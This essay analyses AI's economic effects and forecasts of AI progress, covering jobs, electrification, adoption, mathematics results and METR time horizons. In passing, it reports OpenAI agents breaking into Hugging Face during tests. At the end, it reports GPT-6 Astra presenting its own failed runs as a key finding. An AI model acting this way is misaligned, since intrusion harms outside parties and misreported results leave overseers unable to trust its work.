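There is no sign of mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in November, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), but it fell because people left the labour force. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. Some of those people retired or left the country, but even if the whole million had stayed and looked for work without finding any, unemployment would have been only about 4.6 percent.

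Rainey quotes an economist who called the report "awesomely strong", because employers could hardly add jobs when so few people were looking for work. If workers were that scarce, we would expect employers to raise pay to attract them. But hourly wages had risen 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so the average worker's hourly pay bought slightly less than before.

Office work looks weaker. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, estimate that the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from companies hiring fewer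 people, not from layoffs.

They add that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this caution, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was less than five months old and few companies had reorganised their work around it. The figure of 1.5 million also depends partly on the trend line, and would be smaller if the forecast had assumed slower growth in office work after 2019. A comparison between industries is better evidence that AI played a role. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, while across the whole economy it hardly changed.

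Young people in computing have been hit especially hard. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) describes a report that AI has made finding work as hard for some recent graduates as it would be in a major recession. But a shortage of openings for beginners does not by itself show that AI is breaking the historical pattern, since farm employment also shrank largely because young people stopped entering it. The crucial question is whether today's graduates find other work as good as the jobs they missed out on.

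Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that the count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It could also be too high in places, because a company in trouble may prefer to attribute its cuts to AI. Another count of announced cuts, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. AI's capabilities did not fall by a similar proportion, so these announcements are a poor measure of what it can do.

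Goldman estimated that, as of June, AI's total effect was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. If an occupation's share of today's workforce fell as fast as farming's did in the twentieth century, it would lose about 50,000 jobs a month. The American economy has therefore absorbed a decline several times as fast as the one Goldman attributes to AI, although farming's decline was spread over a century.

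AI has also created work. Lichtenberg reports that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. These jobs fit the old pattern, but they end when the buildings are finished. Cameron reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that Goldman's economists expect employers to hire and fire little through 2027, with larger losses from AI in later years. The weakness in employment may already be spreading. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Goldman described it in August as limited to a few industries, but by late October also mentioned finance, telecommunications and administrative services in a memo.

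Labour's share of income has changed more than employment has. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that it was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), this could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

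In the task model, a lower share for labour means that machines are taking tasks from people faster than people are getting new ones. But modern AI could have caused only the last few points of the fall, because the rest came too early. Crosby gives the share as 63.9 percent in early 2000, and it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the latest fall to output growing faster than wages. That fits automation, but it also fits a boom in businesses that need few workers, since a chipmaker whose profits triple lowers labour's share even if nobody loses a job.

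### What would show that the pattern had broken

The analogy still holds in part, since machines have taken tasks from people, as they always have, and nearly everyone who wants a job still has one. The analogy also implies that people will keep getting the new tasks, but neither the evidence from 2026 nor two centuries of automation tests this. AI cannot yet do everything people might move on to, and no earlier machine could do such a wide range of new work.

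The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would give a better warning that AI was displacing workers than the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have given up looking. Retirement hardly affects this share. If it fell for several years while output kept growing, neither ageing nor weak demand, which misled the Triple Revolution committee, would be a likely explanation. Falling real wages in most occupations, combined with rising output per worker, would also suggest displacement.

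The most direct test is to track how long new occupations last. AI companies already pay people to demonstrate tasks and grade the results so that models can learn from them. AI created these jobs, but their purpose is to make the same work unnecessary later. If jobs like these last for decades, or lead to others that do, AI is following the old pattern. If new occupations keep appearing but AI takes over each within a few years, the pattern has broken, even if unemployment is still low.

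## Does the slow spread of electricity show how fast AI will spread?

AI can change work only as fast as people put it to use, and those who expect this to take decades often cite the electric motor. Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and a year later American factories began driving machines with it. But factory productivity did not take off until the 1920s. In 1989 many economists were puzzled that rapid progress in computing had raised productivity so little. The economist Paul David responded in *Computer and Dynamo* by comparing the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current.

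### From one steam engine to many motors

Until late in the nineteenth century, most factories got their power from a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power to the machines. Devine (1983) describes the drawbacks of this arrangement in *From Shafts to Wires*. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different order. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

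The first factory owners to buy large electric motors mostly put one where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. From the 1890s, some gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally, owners put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. This arrangement, called unit drive, let them place machines in the order the work moved between them.

Most of the gain came from this rearrangement. Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so this lowered total costs by less than 1 percent. With unit drive, owners often reported 20 or 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

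The table uses figures for American manufacturing that Devine compiled in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Motors' share of the power driving machinery | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 1899 | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

For thirty years, motors spread while productivity growth slowed. Then output per hour rose by 72 percent in a decade.

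David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, blame the delay largely on old factories that still worked. An owner who had already paid for a steam-powered plant would keep it as long as

R_old < R_new + iK,

where R_old and R_new are the yearly costs of running the old and new plants, K is the price of the new plant, and i is the fraction of that price that interest and wear cost each year. Suppose the old plant costs $100,000 a year to run and a new one would make the same goods for $80,000. If the new plant costs $300,000 to build and i is 10 percent, its full yearly cost is $110,000, so the owner does better to wait. An owner who has to build anyway, because the old plant has worn out or the business is growing, will choose the new design. A technology that cuts running costs by a fifth may therefore spread only as fast as people put up new buildings.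 If factories last 40 years and owners replace the same number each year, half will still have the old design after 20 years.

Old buildings were only one reason for the timing. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, when large regional power companies replaced many factories' own generators. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Higher wages gave factory owners more reason to save labour, and in the 1920s they also had money to invest. David and Wright think the surge came from this combination. If so, the delay of nearly forty years depended partly on events that had nothing to do with motors, and there is little reason to expect another technology to repeat it exactly.

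David's comparison was a good guide to computers. American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, a few years after he made the comparison, and stayed high for about a decade.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, because a new AI method has to pass through several stages before it affects many people, and something limits the speed of each stage. Jotwell, a site where law professors review one another's work, illustrates the stages with a legal research tool. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference include a way to measure progress at each stage. The table combines the Jotwell example and these measures with limits that he and Kapoor describe.

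| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A developer trains a better language model | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A company builds the model into a legal research tool | Studies of how much the tool helps | The tool has to improve through real use, where errors are costly |
| Early adoption | Some lawyers start using it | Surveys | People take time to change their habits |
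| Adaptation | Law firms reorganise their work around it | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

Narayanan cites the electrification of factories as his precedent for the last stage. Slow adoption can also delay the earlier stages, because developers learn from how people use their products. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to learn to play board games better than any human. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could not let unsafe cars learn by driving on public roads on a large scale.

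Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from organisations that make predictions about individuals. They had earlier collected about 50 such uses of machine learning, including estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used modern ones such as the transformer. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to safety concerns, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation in which it will be used. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors an overwhelming number of false alarms.

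In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that their thesis is about how AI causes its effects, not how large those effects will be. They were replying to the many readers who took "normal" to mean that the effects would be modest. Their central claim is that AI helps or harms people when they deploy it, and that many steps lie between a more capable model and a changed society. People can intervene at many of those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the effects are hard to predict. They write that even Kokotajlo's successful 2021 forecast was mostly wrong about AI's social effects, as he has conceded.

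Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call this a very weak claim. Almost anyone could accept it, but it is too weak to support their forecast that AI will take decades to spread. A process with four stages could take four years or forty, depending on how long each stage lasts. Electricity's timetable is evidence about AI's only where AI faces the same obstacles, and most people don't have to replace a building to start using a chatbot.

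### The case for faster adoption

Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, made a similar objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They think Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions and at a kind of AI that has since become obsolete. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT to check a treatment plan without any of these steps. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Workers often started using AI on their own, sometimes against company policy.

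The group's conclusion that the most eager users will set the pace is true of some outcomes but not others. Productivity depends heavily on the slow majority. If a tenth of companies double their output per worker and the rest stay the same, average output per worker rises by only about a tenth. But a single laboratory could build a dangerous system even if everyone else were cautious.

The group thinks the adopters that matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation and know how to use AI well, so they can apply a new model to their own research at once. The group expects this to start a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, producing systems capable enough to overcome the remaining obstacles to adoption, partly by persuading officials to cut red tape. It accepts that AI will spread more slowly in industries that need robots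 and rebuilt factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated the point about laboratories. They write that their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because the effects still depend on deployment. The guide adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. For instance, a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however intelligent the system that designed the drug.

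This answer works better for benefits than for risks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 while taking the company's own tests, so they did harm before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could count a laboratory's internal use as deployment, but then deployment can follow invention within days, which leaves people much less time to intervene. The AI Futures Project's claim about red tape is weak for a different reason. It is "self-sealing" because it depends on the abilities of a system that nobody has built.

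### Users, hours and output

People on both sides cite adoption figures, but the number of people who use AI, how much they use it, and how much more they produce with it can grow at very different rates.

The number of people using generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) has grown extremely fast. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to company figures recorded in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a total of 1.2 billion. The company reached its first billion about seven months later than it had hoped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). In the United States, 60.8 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Generative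 AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took.

So the number of AI users has not followed the slow pattern. David's explanation of electricity's delay accounts for this well, because K in the factory owner's calculation is close to zero for someone who already has a phone and opens a free chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor made much the same point when they objected that comparisons with the personal computer ignore how expensive computers were. AI needed no new mechanism to gain users quickly, because it didn't face the obstacle that slowed electricity.

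The figures on electric motors measure the share of power, not the number of factories with a motor, so they are more comparable to how much people use AI. By their own estimates, American workers spent 5.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI in August 2026 and saved 2.1 percent, or about 24 minutes per hour of use. Two years earlier, they spent between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of their hours using it.

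Motors took 16 years from their first use in a factory to reach 5 percent of the power driving machinery. Generative AI passed 5 percent of work hours less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a better starting point than AlexNet in 2012, because ordinary workers could use it, as they could the first factory motors. Counting from AlexNet would give up to 14 years, which is hardly faster than the motor. The two shares also measure different things. The motor figure counts the power that motors supplied, while the AI figure counts hours in which people used AI, even if they did most of the work themselves. But the AI figure also covers all work, including the hours of roofers and nurses, who have less use for a chatbot. AI has probably spread faster than motors by this measure too, but we can't say how much faster.

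The rise may also have paused, though one more survey could change that conclusion. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports higher figures from the same survey in May, when 45.2 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs and did so for 6.3 percent of all work hours. By August, the share of workers had fallen to 40.5 percent, about where it had been the previous November. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that the adoption figures it cited, which came from other surveys, were the lowest they would ever be. This survey shows that use does not always rise. Summer holidays may explain some of the fall, since *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) also shows a slight dip in time saved in the third quarter of 2025.

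Use is also very uneven. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share reaches half in only 40 percent of occupations, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The working paper behind that article, by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), finds large differences between people who do very similar work. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 55 percent of workers did not use AI for their jobs even once a month. Another 9 percent said it saved them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all hours saved.

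This unevenness suggests that most of the possible gains are still to come, since many people have not adopted tools that already help colleagues in the same job, though some of those colleagues may have more suitable tasks. Experience seems to increase use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50 percent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task, although the sample left out people who sent no messages in their first 28 days. More demanding use is still rare. A Chinese news report, 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), puts weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office work and programming, at 35 million, about 3 percent of the company's total.

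Hours of use will become a worse measure as AI agents improve. If an agent works all night on a task that took someone five minutes to describe, a survey will record about five minutes of use.

The effect on output is the hardest to see. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.2 percent over the quarter. This was the fastest growth since 2020, but such figures are unreliable, and the bureau had first estimated the annual rate at 3.6 percent. Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the whole year. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Recent growth is faster than in the 2010s but close to the average of the past eighty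 years, and some of it came before ChatGPT.

The survey of workers allows a rough estimate of AI's contribution. The share of hours saved rose from about 1.7 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 2.1 percent in August 2026. If workers used all the extra time to produce more, this accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of the year's 2.4 percent growth. The true effect could be smaller, because some people spend the time on breaks, or larger, because the estimate leaves out most of what agents do alone. A contribution of this size would be hard to detect in a quarterly figure that the bureau has just revised by 1.3 points.

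AI has not yet raised productivity across the economy as electricity eventually did. In the 1920s, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. By contrast, manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019, and it fell slightly in the third quarter of 2026. That is not surprising, because people use AI mainly in offices.

So far, then, output has followed the old pattern of a long delay. This does little to settle the dispute, because the AI Futures Project expected the decisive changes to begin inside laboratories rather than across the whole economy.

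### A hospital and an AI laboratory

A hospital and an AI laboratory could get very different results from the same model, partly because their mistakes have such different costs. Suppose that a tool saves $10 each time someone uses it and makes a serious error once in 1,000 uses. If an error in the laboratory's code costs $500 to fix, errors cost an average of 50 cents per use, and the tool is well worth having. If an error in the hospital kills a patient and costs $1 million in damages alone, the average is $1,000 per use. The hospital should wait until the tool is more than 100 times as reliable, with less than one serious error per 100,000 uses.

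The hospital also needs evidence that the tool has become that reliable. If a tool has an error rate of p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent uses is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5 percent when n is about 3/p. To be reasonably sure that the error rate is below one in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 uses without a serious error. A laboratory can run that many automatic tests of its code overnight, but a hospital would need to use the tool on 300,000 patients.

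In its reply about self-driving cars, the AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently would not need decades of practice. That is a good answer about learning, but the calculation above does not depend on how quickly the driver learned. We let teenagers drive after a short test because millions of earlier teenagers have shown us roughly how dangerous they are. A new AI driver has no such record, and its developers may have to build a new one after a major redesign.

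Doctors can use ChatGPT long before hospitals rely on AI, because the doctors check its answers. A bad suggestion harms a patient only if the doctor fails to notice it, so the doctor and model together can have a low error rate even when the model alone does not. But patients still wait for the same appointments, blood tests and beds. A hospital whose doctors all consult a chatbot is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts that carried power to its machines. Such factories saved some coal, but the larger gains came only when their owners rearranged the work.

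An AI laboratory has much less to rearrange, at least for programming. Its work is already on computers, its staff can connect new tools themselves, and no regulator has to approve a change to its code. Claude's share of new code at Anthropic rose from a few percent to more than 80 percent in about 15 months, while electric motors took 30 years to go from 5 to 78 percent of factory power. A forecast of adoption inside Anthropic based on electricity's timetable would have been badly wrong, although the reasons electricity spread slowly would have suggested that adoption there would be fast.

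Those reasons do apply to the physical side of a laboratory's work. Its engineers can start using a better model within hours, but a new chip factory or power station takes much longer to build, and whoever builds it has to recover the cost over many years.

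## How have forecasts of AI progress from past patterns turned out?

Forecasts about AI and the economy can take decades to check, but the target dates for several forecasts about AI's capabilities have already passed. Some of these forecasters relied on past patterns, and others expected AI to break them.

### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began a four-month tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants included 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate prediction, and 80 experts on the threats (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, at 2.3 percent, and the experts put it at 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July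 2025.

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. On this question the superforecasters, who gave the event a 2.3 percent chance, scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts scored 0.84. Both scores are close to 1, the worst possible, although the experts thought the event almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did.

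The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The experts seem to have done better on AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, experts gave the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6 percent, while superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent.

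Such an average can mislead if it leaves out advances that did not occur. If a forecaster gives each of 20 advances a 10 percent chance and two of them happen, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the average forecast for those two is still only 10 percent.

Superforecasters usually start from base rates and adjust for the details of the case, so their error on the Olympiad is some evidence against relying on precedent and some against their adjustments. They could also have learned from the experts, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views on the threats, despite months of discussion and rewards for sharing good arguments.

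### Mathematics in 2026

The sharpest break with a past pattern so far came a year after the Olympiad result. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a December analysis, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

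At most 31 solutions in those 34 years is about 0.9 a year, so a forecaster who relied on the average would have expected fewer than one in six months. A forecaster who assumed that every year would match the record would have expected two. If solutions arrive independently at an average of λ per period, the probability of exactly k in one period is

λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!.

Under a Poisson model with a mean of 2, the chance of 32 or more solutions is about 2 in 10²⁷. The model assumes that solutions arrive independently, which was reasonable while separate people worked on separate problems, but one new AI model can solve dozens at once. So the calculation shows that the old process was no longer producing the solutions, but not how surprised we should be.

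Solving math problems used to be slow because few people could attempt any given problem, and an attempt could take years. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's claim that almost all came from a single AI agent and a single prompt. The success rate was only 9 percent, but the model produced hundreds of results because it could attempt thousands of problems.

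The attempts were also cheap. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) guess that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failures cost as much as successes, all 4,000 attempts cost $400,000 to $4 million, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000 per published result. Even the higher figure per result is less than a university pays a mathematician for a few months. OpenAI says 63 percent of the results solve their problem completely and another 27 percent solve special cases.

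Computers had contributed to famous proofs before, as in 1976, when a computer checked the many cases in the proof that four colours are enough for any map. But people had devised the argument for that proof, and the new mechanism is that AI can find the argument itself.

AI often solves mathematical problems with techniques that people already had. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes being stunned to recognise a favourite trick of his, borrowed from another branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A model that has learned thousands of such tricks can try them on far more problems than a person could.

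AI does not seem to have solved only the easier problems. A counterexample can be easier to find than a general proof, since one case is enough to refute a conjecture. Leech and colleagues classify 21 percent of OpenAI's results as counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's solutions and a quarter of the solutions people had found over the previous decade.

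The count depends on the ranking, and frequent mention in papers is an imperfect measure of importance. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by using language models to compare their importance in pairs. Leech and colleagues count 90 of those 500 problems among OpenAI's October results alone, so the change is large under either ranking.

One of those results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the relevant region. OpenAI's model ruled them out in a quarter of the region, a result that Tim Santens, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had considered "complete science fiction". Forty-five days later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's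 model Claude proved the whole hypothesis.

The forecast of two problems in six months is a reconstruction, but its failure is still instructive. A sensible forecaster in early 2026 would also have considered that AI models often failed to multiply large numbers in 2023 and won Olympiad gold in 2025. That progress gave some warning, which the record of human mathematicians did not.

### A trend in AI itself

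The best-known measure of AI's own progress comes from METR. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks and then test AI models on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. A simple form of the curve that METR fits is

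p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks.

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour. Someone who extended the trend for 20 months would have predicted

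1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

for November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On the old trend, 27 hours would not have come until about December 2027.

The trend did reasonably well at first. By November 2025 it implied a horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR measured 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but the margin of error ran from under two hours to 21 hours, which includes the trend's figure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January with more tasks, then estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so forecasters had to choose which trend to extend.

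In January 2026 Cotra, whose *Biological Anchors* forecast had also been too slow, predicted the time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she chose 24 because progress might have sped up, and gave an 80 percent chance that the figure would be below about 40. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

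With a few weeks of the year left, METR's published figure is closer to Cotra's first forecast than to the one that replaced it. The comparison is slightly unfair to her second forecast because METR has changed its tasks, and the new ones seem to give lower estimates. The best model reached 27 hours in November. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model nine months earlier should have reached about five hours on the new tasks, but METR had estimated 12 hours for it on the old ones. That earlier estimate had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra's second forecast might still be right for the tasks she had in mind, but nobody can measure that.

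Doublings of AI time horizons do not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Models could therefore get from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Since horizons doubled faster after models had passed the easier range, they probably understate how much progress has sped up.

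METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses the company's internal data to examine why AI progress sped up. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

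Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the increase to a different cause, reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Once developers had learned to use it, the same amount of research produced more progress. If either explanation is right, the trend changed because its cause changed, as Yudkowsky had argued would happen with Moore's law.

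People had produced nearly every result in the mathematicians' record, so it contained almost no information about what AI would do. METR's trend, by contrast, came from AI systems that developers were improving by much the same means from one year to the next. Extending the mathematicians' record would have given an answer at least 16 times too low, and extending METR's trend would have given one about four times too low. The two multiples measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is what we would expect from the argument from mechanisms. A trend in AI's own performance was a useful guide in 2026, unlike a trend in human performance, so it is too crude to say that past patterns failed.

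Even a trend in AI's own performance applies only to the kind of work researchers measured it on. A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can immediately tell success from failure, which helps explain why AI has advanced faster in mathematics and programming than on tasks like these.

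### Forecasts that expected a break

People who expect AI to depart from the past have made checkable forecasts too. The most famous are in *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. It accurately described the AI agents of mid-2025 as impressive but unreliable. GPT-5, released that August, could complete software tasks that take a person a little over two hours about half the time. In the scenario, AI assistants speed up a leading company's research on algorithms by 50 percent in early 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October, which is a slightly different quantity, but Mowshowitz reads the estimate as several months ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027* also predicted turmoil in the job market for junior programmers by late 2026, and recent computing graduates have struggled to find work.

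The scenario looks far too optimistic about the length of tasks that AI can do reliably. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares it with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, the scenario's time horizons are 111 times as long as those in the OpenAI data and 114 times as long as those in the Google data. Horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 and 41 times as long. Real research tasks are messier than test tasks, and the people who assign them have information about the project that the AI lacks.

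The scenario's forecast was slightly too slow for research and a hundred times too fast for tasks. One possible explanation is that it was wrong about how the two are connected. AI may not need to finish month-long projects alone to double the pace of research if it can do thousands of short jobs while people supervise. In that case, the forecast of faster research was right partly for the wrong reasons, and its success is weaker evidence for the scenario's later steps, which require AI to work with much less supervision.

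Other forecasts based on causes erred in both directions, predicting too much progress or too little. In August 2025, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that he had found the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. If developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, models might have reached an eight-hour horizon by then. Developers did expand it, but the best models reached only a little over two hours. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, while METR's estimate was about 2. He had identified a real cause but twice misjudged when its effect would be large.

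In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They gave a causal reason: much of what decides an election is chance, and they think skilled people already forecast about as well as anyone can.

The Brier score shows how such a ceiling works. If an event has a true probability of q and someone forecasts p, their expected score is

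q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

A forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, depends partly on chance and partly on skill. For an event with a 30 percent chance, a perfect forecaster can expect 0.21, and a person who says 40 percent can expect 0.22. Even a superintelligence could improve on that person by only 0.01. A proof has no such element of chance, so this argument for a ceiling in forecasting gave no reason to expect one in mathematics.

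Narayanan and Kapoor set no deadline for their two predictions and didn't say how large a margin would count as "meaningfully". A large and repeated AI victory would refute the predictions, but without a deadline they can't be confirmed the way a forecast for 2026 can. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised when models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

### An employer's standard

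Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on work its own staff do, such as designing charts and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models met an average of 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. In one trial, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

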